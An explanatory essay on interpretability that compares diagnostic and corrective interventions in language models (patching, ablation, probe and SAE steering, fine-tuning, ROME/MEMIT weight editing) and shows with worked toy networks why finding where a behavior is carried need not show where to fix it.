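# Diagnostic and corrective interventions in interpretability: does finding what carries information show how to fix a behavior?

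## Five kinds of intervention and what each is meant to achieve

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that studies how a neural network produces its output by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this research uses interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and observes what happens to the output. A *diagnostic intervention* tests which part of a model carries a piece of information or causes a behavior. A *corrective intervention* aims to change the model's behavior in a wanted way while doing little damage otherwise.

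Suppose a language model names the wrong city for a landmark. One researcher may ask which layer supplies the city's name. Another may ask what change would make the model name the right city, however the user words the question, without changing where it places other landmarks. Many methods assume that finding what carries the information also shows how to fix the behavior.

### Activations and weights

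Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. In Alpaca-7B, Stanford's instruction-following version of Meta's Llama model, the list is 4,096 numbers long. The model has 32 layers, and each layer adds two things to the list:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

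*Attention heads* move information between tokens. For example, a head at the word "is" can copy information that an earlier layer wrote at the word "Needle". Alpaca-7B has 32 heads per layer, 1,024 in all. The *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer* works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list h by a matrix W_in, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out. Leaving out a normalization step, MLP(h) = W_out·σ(W_in·h). Researchers call the numbers between the two matrices *neurons*. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

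The entries of the matrices are *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from those weights while processing one input, including the residual stream, the neurons and the outputs of heads, and they last only for that run. Changing an activation therefore affects only that run, while changing a weight affects every later run that uses it.

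### Patching

*Patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The researcher needs two matched inputs, for instance two sentences that differ only in a name. Let a be the activation of some component in the run under test, a + δ the activation of the same component in the other run, and M a score taken from the output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The effect of the patch is

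Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat this as the reference test for causal claims about components. It is slow because each component needs its own run, so practitioners often substitute attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying the gradient of M by δ. The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly. Its leading error is ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and Zhang and Wang traced most of that error to nonlinearities later in the network rather than at the patched component. A map of important components made this way may therefore rank them wrongly before anyone uses it. Researchers build such maps into *circuits*, sets of connected components that they claim produce one behavior.

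The form of patching that matters most for the debate about repair is *causal tracing*, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to find where a model recalls facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". An embedding is the list of numbers with which a token enters the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the embeddings' usual spread, and the model mostly loses the answer.
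3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the model continue.

The tracing effect of that activation is

p(true answer | noised subject, restored activation) − p(true answer | noised subject)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one, a large drop that restoring an activation could reverse. Researchers often restore a window of neighboring layers at once, because a single layer's contribution can be too small to detect.

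Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP or only the attention contributions at that token, and the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also repeated the tracing with the MLP outputs frozen at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, which suggests that clean early states influence the answer only through the middle MLP layers.

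A patching experiment succeeds when it reliably shows which parts of the model affect the output. It does not improve the model. The model could already output that the Space Needle was in Seattle before the researcher disrupted that ability, and the patch restored part of it.

### Ablation

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The researcher replaces its activation a with a neutral value a₀, either zero or an average over many inputs, and measures M(a) − M(a₀). Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while causal tracing tests whether one clean activation is enough to restore an answer. The two tests can give different results, for instance when another component performs the same function and compensates for the ablated one.

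Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used ablation to test a claim about very small parts. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To find candidates they raised each neuron from zero to its actual value w and added up the gradient of the right answer's probability p along the way:

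attribution = w · ∫₀¹ ∂p(αw)/∂w dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored high across most rewordings of the same fact, about four per fact out of nearly 37,000. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons picked only for being strongly active lowered the probability by about 1.5%.

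Ablation can also serve as a correction. Dai and colleagues tried to erase a whole relation, such as people's places of birth, by finding the 20 neurons most common among its facts and setting those neurons' output weights to zero. For birthplaces, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, roughly doubled on the target relation (from 1,450 to 2,996) and rose by 1% on other relations. Erasing work locations raised perplexity by 141% on the target and 10% on other relations. The increases on other relations are *off-target effects*, unwanted changes outside the intended correction. Anyone using ablation as a repair has to account for these effects, while someone using it only to learn what a neuron does can treat them as another finding.

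### Steering, with probes and sparse autoencoders

Steering usually begins with a way to read activations, such as a *probe*, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from them. A linear probe, the common form, estimates the probability that the property is present in an activation a as s(w·a + c), where s maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is called a *detection direction*, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher this probability. Probing doesn't change the model's computation, so a good probe shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

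A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds many directions at once, without labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation a as a long list of mostly zero entries, f = ReLU(E·a + c), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a ≈ D·f + d. It is trained to rebuild activations accurately using few nonzero entries. Each entry is an *SAE feature*, ideally one that a person can interpret, and has its own column of D, which is a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers use features diagnostically, by noting which are active or by ablating them, and correctively, by adding a feature's column to the activations.

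*Steering* adds a chosen vector v to activations while the model runs:

h → h + m·v

The number m sets the strength. If adding v changes the behavior, v is a *control direction*. Whether detection and control directions coincide has to be tested, although a common method derives both from the same data. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reproduced one such method, inference-time intervention, in Alpaca-7B. The method runs the model on questions with truthful and untruthful answers, trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads, and selects the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. For each selected head, it subtracts the average activation on untruthful answers from the average on truthful ones, scales the difference by how much activations normally vary in that direction, and adds the result at every token the model generates.

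The shift is the same for every input and stops when the researcher turns it off. It succeeds if the model's text shows more of the target behavior and is still useful. Wang and Veitch therefore used truthfulness multiplied by informativeness as their score, because a model could avoid all false statements by declining to answer.

### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* is further training. The developer supplies examples of the desired behavior and computes a loss that is high when the model departs from them. Gradient descent then changes the weights step by step from W to W + ΔW. Training can update all the weights or only those in one layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular variant, reduces the number of trained parameters by writing ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, B·A, and training only those.

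Fine-tuning permanently changes the model's weights, and the change applies to every input. It requires no theory of where a behavior comes from, because the gradient spreads the change across whichever weights the developer leaves trainable. For the same reason, a successful run gives little evidence of where the behavior was. Developers judge the result by the model's behavior on new examples and by whether its other abilities have survived.

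### Weight editing

*Weight editing* makes a targeted change to a model's weights, often by a formula, to alter one fact or behavior. The standard example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues built to test their findings from causal tracing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key k, and the product W·k is the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents "Space Needle" and a value that makes the model output "Paris".

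For the key k₀, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, records the neurons at the name's last token, and averages. For the value v₀, gradient descent searches for a vector that, in place of the MLP's normal output at that token, makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the tower does not turn into something else on the way. ROME then writes the pair into the matrix:

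new W = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₀ − W·k₀) / ((C⁻¹k₀)ᵀk₀)

C summarizes which keys normally occur, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k₀ gives exactly v₀, because the denominator cancels. For any other key k, the output moves by Λ times (C⁻¹k₀)ᵀk, a number that is small when k has little in common with k₀. The formula stores the new pair exactly while minimizing the squared error on the other stored pairs. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column times a single row.

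A successful edit must do more than produce "Paris" on one prompt. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert, and tested whether the model preferred the new answer on the original prompt and on paraphrases, and whether neighboring subjects kept their true answers. In GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 100%, 96.4% and 75.4% of these tests, respectively. The unedited model passes only 78.1% of the neighbor tests. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also passed 100% of the tests on original prompts, but only 40.4% of those on neighbors. With a limit on the size of the weight changes, fine-tuning passed 70.3% of the neighbor tests but only 48.7% of the paraphrase tests. Human raters found ROME's text less fluent than that of the size-limited fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic scores.

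Hase and colleagues use graded scores instead of pass/fail ones. The rewrite score is (p′ − p)/(1 − p), where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. It measures the share of the possible gain that the edit achieved. The paraphrase score is the same quantity on reworded prompts. The neighborhood score is 1 − |p′ − p|/(0.5 + |p − 0.5|), computed on prompts about a similar subject. A score of 1 means the edit left the probability unchanged.

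ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits thousands at once (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*). The change to a layer is R·Kᵀ(C + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of K are the new keys, the columns of R are the gaps between the wanted and current values, and C now also includes a factor that sets how strongly to protect old memories. Because the residual stream is a sum, MEMIT spreads each edit over a range of layers, with each supplying part of the new value. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gave 96.7% of the new answers, and 89.7% when the questions were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%.

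| Intervention | Formula | What changes | How long, and on which inputs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | M(a + δ) − M(a), with a + δ from another run | An activation | One run, on one matched pair of inputs | A reliable measure of how much the part affects the output |
| Ablation | M(a) − M(a₀) | A component's contribution | The test runs; permanently if the researcher zeroes the weights | A reliable measure of whether the model needs the part; in a repair, loss of the unwanted behavior alone |
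| Steering | h + m·v | Activations at chosen places | While switched on; the same shift on every input | More of the target behavior, in text that stays useful |
| Fine-tuning | W + ΔW, with ΔW from gradient descent | Many weights or few | Permanently, on every input | Right behavior on new examples, other abilities intact |
| Weight editing | W + Λ·(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ in ROME | One or a few matrices | Permanently; strongest where the input matches the key | The new answer survives rewording, and neighbors keep theirs |

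### Weight changes that are steering

The table seems to fall into two halves, with methods that touch activations in the upper rows and methods that touch weights in the lower. The algebra does not respect that division. Take a matrix W that acts on an activation o, and add a rank-one change b·aᵀ. The output becomes

(W + b·aᵀ)·o = W·o + ⟨a, o⟩·b

where ⟨a, o⟩ is the inner product of a and o, a single number. The edited matrix does what it did before and then adds the vector b, with strength ⟨a, o⟩. That is steering along b, at a strength that depends on the input. If a is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 5) receives three times b and an activation of (0, 5) receives nothing. Wang and Veitch used this identity to turn the search for the best steering vector into a fine-tuning problem.

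ROME has this form, with b = Λ and a = C⁻¹k₀. It steers the MLP's output toward the new fact, strongly when the current key resembles the subject and weakly otherwise. Its middle step, the search for v₀, is an even plainer case because it replaces an activation and changes no weights. The earlier method of editing knowledge neurons also has this form, with a picking out one neuron. Dai and colleagues changed a fact by subtracting the old answer's word embedding from a neuron's output weights and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The edit therefore adds this combination to the MLP's output in proportion to the neuron's activation.

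Ordinary steering, with a constant vector, is an even simpler weight change. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding m·v to the output of a linear layer equals adding m·v to the layer's bias, the constant that it adds to every output. They put fine-tuning of a single layer, LoRA and steering into one formula,

change in activation = m₁·ΔW·h + m₂·Δb

in which steering has only the second term and LoRA, in its standard form, only the first. The three also behaved alike in their experiments on two models of seven and nine billion parameters. As they turned up the strength, the model's preference for the target concept first rose in a nearly straight line and then leveled off, while its ability to produce a coherent and relevant answer was best near zero strength and declined from there.

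A desired change in activation can also be translated into a weight change, though not a unique one. Suppose that on one input, a matrix receives the activation x and its output should shift by δ. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that the rank-one changes that achieve this are exactly those of the form δ·wᵀ/⟨w, x⟩, for any vector w with ⟨w, x⟩ ≠ 0. They all have the same effect on that input but can differ on others. Choosing w = x gives the smallest change to the matrix, while ROME's choice amounts to w = C⁻¹x, which limits the effect on keys that occur often. Knowing what an activation should have been in one case therefore determines the vector b but not when the model should receive it, and that choice determines how the edit affects neighbors and paraphrases.

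More elaborate methods make the distinction between steering and weight editing even less clear. The method in *WAQS* (2026) steers along the gradient of a quadratic probe, so the direction of the push depends on the input. Because this gradient is a matrix times the input plus a constant, the whole procedure can be folded into the model's weights. In *steering language models with weight arithmetic*, the steering vector is the difference between the weights of two small fine-tunes, one toward a behavior and one toward its opposite. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small model by editing its weights directly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit was steering with a strength that depends on the current activations.

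Steering and fine-tuning are not interchangeable everywhere. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes of both kinds inside an MLP layer. Shifting the layer's input produces terms of the same form as changing the input-side matrices, but reproducing a change to the output matrix requires steering after the MLP. Steering works better still after the whole layer, once the MLP's contribution has been added to the residual stream. Small trained adapters placed there, which compute the shift from the current activation, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average with 0.04% as many trained parameters. The two methods still act on different quantities. If a layer outputs x + W·F(x), fine-tuning W can reweight F(x) but can't change x, while steering the output acts on the sum.

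The kinds of intervention differ more in where the change comes from and what the researcher compares it with than in which part of the model they change. In patching, the researcher takes a vector from another run of the same model and measures how far the output moves. For a correction, the researcher gets a vector or matrix from optimization or from contrasting examples, and the correction has to work on every input it will be applied to. A patch left in place permanently would be a poor correction because it would use one sentence's activation for every later sentence.

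### The assumption behind "locate, then edit"

Diagnosis and repair have developed together. Hase and colleagues describe the assumption linking them, which is that one should edit a model "by first localizing a behavior to a specific component" and then changing that component. *Localization* here means a claim that a behavior or a piece of information depends on a particular part of the model. They called the assumption reasonable, but found almost no correlation across individual facts between the strength of the tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there.

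In early work on knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues identified the few neurons that seemed to express a fact and edited the weights associated with them. The model stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the intended new one in 34.4%. In a *random-location control*, they made the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which removed the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one. This suggests that location mattered a good deal, although the targeted edit usually failed to produce the new answer, and they presented it as a proof of concept.

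ROME gave the idea its standard form. Meng and colleagues proposed, based on their tracing results, that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall a subject's properties while the model processes the subject's last token. They then edited at many layers and tokens. The edits worked best at that token and in middle layers, with generalization peaking at layer 18, compared with layer 15 for single-state tracing. They read this as confirmation of the tracing, so they used tracing to decide where to edit and the edit's success to support the tracing. But they also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer does little to show that the fact was already stored there.

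Tracing in GPT-J pointed to MLP layers 3 to 8, so Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT to spread each new fact across all six. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) similarly edits layers 3 to 10 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the band where disabling the MLPs reduces the tracing effect most relative to disabling attention, though it also scores eight candidate bands on the same 1,000 facts.

Hase and colleagues observed that such demonstrations do not test whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the chosen location is necessary, or whether it is the best one available. Even when an edit works at the location the diagnosis identified, edits elsewhere might work just as well.

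### Three meanings of "localized"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "localized", which covers three claims that need different evidence.

Information about a property is *readable* from a part of the model if a probe using only that part can predict the property on new inputs. To show that the information is concentrated there, the probe must also outperform probes on other parts of the same size, because a model may hold the same information in many places.

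Patching and ablation can show that a behavior is *causally dependent* on a part of the model. Researchers should state whether the part is enough to produce the behavior, necessary for it, or both. The result holds only for the replacement used, because replacing a part's activations with noise, zeros or activations from another prompt can change which parts appear to matter.

A behavior can also be *changeable* through a part of the model. Researchers show this by correcting the behavior with a change confined to that part, then checking that the correction holds for paraphrases and doesn't disrupt the model's behavior on neighboring inputs. Under a strict definition, only changes to the model's own weights count, which excludes steering as researchers usually apply it. Showing that the part is special requires comparing it with other parts under the same method and limits, because an edit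 can create a route to an answer where none existed.

Each claim also holds only for a particular size and choice of units. Something that looks scattered over thousands of neurons may take only a handful of SAE features to describe.

The knowledge-neuron experiments provide some evidence of all three kinds about the same type of component. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that tended to express the fact and close to zero on other sentences, so their activation could be used to distinguish the two. Zeroing the neurons reduced the correct answer's probability by 29%, which shows that the answer depended on them clearly but only partly. Rewriting the weights behind them produced the intended answer in about a third of cases.

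## Formal reasons why the two questions can have different answers

Under these definitions, the part of a network that carries a behavior need not be the part through which a developer can fix it. Networks with only two parts are enough to show this, and a reader can check every step by hand.

### An idle path can carry a repair

Take a network in which two parallel paths, A and B, add up to the output:

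y = w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B

Here x_A and x_B are the inputs to the paths, and w_A and w_B are the paths' weights. On the prompt under study, both inputs are 1, w_A = 3 and w_B = 0, so y = 3. When y is above zero, the model gives the old answer, which a developer wants to remove.

A researcher traces the behavior by corrupting both inputs to 0, which brings y to 0. Restoring A's clean input returns y to 3 (100% recovery), while restoring B's leaves y at 0 (0% recovery). Ablation also shows that the old answer comes through A, since removing A lowers y from 3 to 0 and removing B doesn't change it.

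The developer can now fix it in at least two ways. Setting w_A to −1 gives y = −1, and setting w_B to −4 gives y = 3 − 4 = −1. Each edit changes one weight by 4, and both produce the same output on this prompt.

Restoring a path measures its contribution w·x, where w is the path's present weight and x is its input. Changing the weight by Δw changes the output by Δw·x, which doesn't depend on w. An edit therefore needs the path to receive input, but doesn't need it to contribute to the output already. In a transformer, every MLP layer reads the residual stream, so many layers receive information about a sentence's subject. This makes it plausible that any middle MLP layer could store a fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured.

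The two edits differ on other prompts. Suppose a rewording of the question activates A but not B, so that x_A = 1 and x_B = 0. With the edit at B, y is 3 again and the old answer returns, while with the edit at A, y stays at −1. Tracing had identified the better place to edit, but a developer who tested only the original prompt would not have found this out. If the rewording instead produced the old answer through a third path, neither edit would prevent it.

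Fine-tuning both weights on the original prompt does not solve the problem. The gradient of y with respect to each weight is that weight's input, which is 1 for both, so gradient descent lowers them equally and reaches y = −1 at w_A = 1 and w_B = −2. On the rewording, y is then 1, so the model gives the old answer again. But if the developer trains on both prompts with a target of −1 for each, the only solution is w_A = −1 and w_B = 0, which puts the whole correction on path A without any tracing.

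### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Now let the output be the larger of two contributions, y = max(a, b), with a = b = 3. Ablating a leaves y = max(0, 3) = 3, and the same is true of b. If corruption sets both to 0, restoring either one returns y to 3. Each part is therefore sufficient for the original output, but neither is necessary. To lower y to −1, the developer has to lower both a and b, or edit y itself later in the network. Ablating each part separately would identify neither as worth editing, while restoration would identify both, but editing only one of them would fail.

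If the output is the minimum of the two parts instead of the maximum, each part is necessary but neither is sufficient, and changing one is enough to fix the behavior. A sum falls between these two cases.

| Rule, with a = b = 3 | Clean y | y after ablating a | y after restoring only a | Ways to reach y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Lower both parts to −1 |
| min(a, b) | 3 | 0 | 0 | Lower either part to −1 |
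| a + b | 6 | 3 | 3 | Lower either part by 7, or divide the 7 between them |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the maximum and minimum as OR and AND gates. Causal tracing is a form of what they call denoising, which tests for sufficiency and so can miss AND gates. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests for necessity. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron that responds to the combination. Noising finds both. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted. Yet disabling the head would stop the model from producing "Prize", so tracing would have missed a good place to intervene.

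Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They searched for important connections by both noising and denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER, meaning that they sum. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one barely changed the output for OR gates, but did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates. For ADDER gates, the second removal added clearly to the damage from the first.

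Their theoretical result is that the smallest circuit that can still perform a task must include every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate, while the smallest set of connections whose removal destroys the task must include every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. Researchers usually look for small circuits that reproduce a behavior, and such a circuit can leave out connections that a developer would have to cut to stop the behavior.

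Redundancy can also help a developer. Chen and colleagues point out that removing a connection for one task doesn't conflict with another task that uses the connection only as one input to an OR gate. They leave this idea for future work.

Complete redundancy of the max(a, b) kind is probably the exception in real models. In GPT-2 small, ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds. The gate counts are less informative because they depended on the search method. A greedy search returned nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, while a method that learns which connections to keep returned many more ADDER connections. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, had also cautioned that causes in neural networks mostly add up, so each one can be detected, and that nobody had yet shown fully redundant, simultaneously active causes in a large language model.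 Partial redundancy is common, but it often appears only after a researcher has removed something.

### Compensation after ablation

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy that name to the end of the sentence. The logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, averaged 3.56. Removing all the name movers at once lowered it by only 5% because other heads then supplied the name. The researchers called the eight of these with the most direct influence backup name movers.

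The backups differ from the two parts of max(a, b) because they contribute little until the main heads are gone. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula y = x + f, where f is 0 while x has its normal value and otherwise equals the missing amount. If x is normally 3, the clean output is 3 + 0, and ablating x makes it 0 + 3. Neither test on the intact model finds the backup, because ablating f removes nothing and restoring its clean value of 0 restores nothing. A researcher can find it only by ablating x first and then searching again.

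Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. But McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the top answer changed. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of what the replacement removed. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score but now lowered it less.

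At that rate of compensation, if a layer supplies 3 units of support for an answer, ablating it reduces support by only 0.9 units, so the layer looks less important than it is. If a developer deletes the layer's contribution as a repair, 2.1 units of support for the old answer remain, so the repair is weaker than the layer's direct contribution would suggest.

The effect is less regular in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families, using a million tokens of training text for most of them. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete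 on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Since a few components matter far more than the rest, Rushing and Nanda expect the important ones to usually remain visible even when ablation greatly underestimates their effect. A map of important components based on ablation is more likely to be wrong about borderline ones.

Some of the compensation comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before the final readout, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains, including other support for the same answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. They tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where it mattered most. The amplification occurred on 91% of those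 tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Compensation therefore depends partly on how the researcher ablates, and a repair that changes a component's output but keeps its size about the same might cause less of it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a coefficient already present in the intact model, and that different kinds of ablation differ only in how much of the same disturbance they apply. The evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models and the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small. If this is right, even a small steering vector would meet a small amount of compensation, which developers would have to allow for when choosing the vector's strength.

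### Reading a property and changing the output

Detection and control can come apart even when nothing is redundant. Let a hidden label z be +1 or −1, for example because a statement is true or false. The network copies it into two activations and computes its output from one of them:

h₁ = z + noise of standard deviation 0.01

h₂ = 0.2·z + noise of standard deviation 0.2

y = 5·h₂

On average, y is +1 when z is +1 and −1 when z is −1. The mean activations of the two groups differ by (2, 0.4).

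The linear classifier that best tells the groups apart has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹·(mean for z = +1 − mean for z = −1)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The two noises are independent here, so Σ simply holds their variances, 0.0001 and 0.04, and the weights are 2/0.0001 = 20,000 and 0.4/0.04 = 10. Scaled to length 1, this direction is (1, 0.0005), almost wholly along h₁.

Steering with this vector has almost no effect. Even when scaled up to the length of the difference of means, about 2.04, it shifts h₂ by 0.001 and y by 0.005. Adding the difference of means itself shifts h₂ by 0.4 and y by 2, which moves the average output from −1 to +1.

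The classifier separates the groups accurately. They lie 200 standard deviations apart on h₁ and only 2 apart on h₂, so a classifier limited to h₂ would be wrong about 16% of the time. But the output doesn't depend on h₁, and the classifier's accuracy can't show that.

This problem came up earlier in neuroscience, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against taking a classifier's large weights as a sign of where the brain processes something. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, even though the second contains no signal. In another of their examples, the irrelevant sensor gets twice the weight of the relevant one. A surgeon who used such weights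 to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the intended target in place.

Haufe and colleagues' examples depend on noise that the sensors share, while the one above depends on noise of unequal size, but the remedy is the same. They distinguish the filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Multiplying a filter by the data's covariance gives the pattern, up to scale. In the example above, multiplying each weight in (20,000, 10) by its noise variance gives (2, 0.4), the difference of means.

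The pattern is only a partial guide to repair. Its h₁ component is five times its h₂ component, though h₁ has no influence on y. Steering along the pattern will therefore have an off-target effect if another behavior depends on h₁. The most efficient direction for moving y is its gradient, (0, 5), which cannot be found from recordings of z, h₁ and h₂ alone. Finding it requires intervening on the network or inspecting the weights applied to the activations. Adding a difference of means can even make the behavior worse. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report one that separated real from invented entities perfectly but made a model fabricate more when they added it.

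### When the answers have to agree

Suppose an activation m in a network contains everything the later layers receive, so that the output is y = g(m) for every input of interest. Copying m from a run on another input then makes the output exactly what it was in that run. Restoring m recovers 100% of the behavior and corrupting it can lose 100%, so m is both sufficient and necessary. The later layers can't reconstruct what was lost, because they receive no other information.

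Likewise, a correction made earlier in the network can fix a wrong output only by changing m on that input. If a correction gives m a suitable value on every input, the output will be correct on every input.

The argument works only if all paths pass through m, including paths that currently carry nothing. In the first example the old answer went only through A, but B was a route around A with a weight of zero. The diagnosis and the repair must also concern the same inputs, because a point through which everything passes on one prompt may be only one of several routes on another. Finally, success has to include robustness. If a developer counts only the original prompt, the edits at A and B are equally good, and the tracing result gives no reason to prefer either.

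Even under these conditions, the two questions have the same answer only about where to intervene, and a repair also requires knowing what change to make. Patching shows what happens when m takes values from existing runs, but the correction may require a value that no run has produced. Changing g, the computation after m, may work just as well, so m need not be the only place for a repair.

### How far real networks meet the conditions

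Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks at the level of neurons, attention heads or SAE features, the units that people can most easily interpret. The number of routes between two units grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The entire residual stream is a bottleneck, since each layer passes its results on through it. But it has to include every token, because later attention heads can fetch information from any earlier one. For a 20-token prompt in Alpaca-7B, that is 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. Knowing that a behavior depends on all of them gives a developer almost no guidance.

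Smaller units fall short by varying amounts. In Meng and colleagues' tracing experiments, restoring the best single state recovered on average just under half of what the noise had removed, so that state was a major route for factual recall but not the only one. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference when they disabled everything else. It still failed their hardest test, which searches for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart after the removal, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the model had routes that the circuit lacked.

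Researchers can look for these routes directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit, measures which previously weak components have become important, and adds them to the account. This makes the account more useful for planning a repair, because it includes the components that would take over. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between noising and denoising based on which gates are likely, and Mueller recommends using both. Mueller also suggests that missed causes may partly explain why the components that matter most in tracing are not the best ones to edit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, sets a similar standard for circuits: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Patches along a chosen direction need particular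 care, since they can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

The requirement of using the same inputs is easy to violate without noticing. A patch responds only to what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds the parts that represent the language. Neither result shows what the model does with a question worded in some third way. The backup name movers are a real instance of the bypass in the first example. On the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, these heads contribute little in the intact model, but Rushing and Nanda point out that in more general text they sometimes move names there too. An edit confined to the main name movers could therefore pass every test on the original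 sentences and fail elsewhere. Circuits can also move during training, so a map made before fine-tuning may no longer describe the model afterwards.

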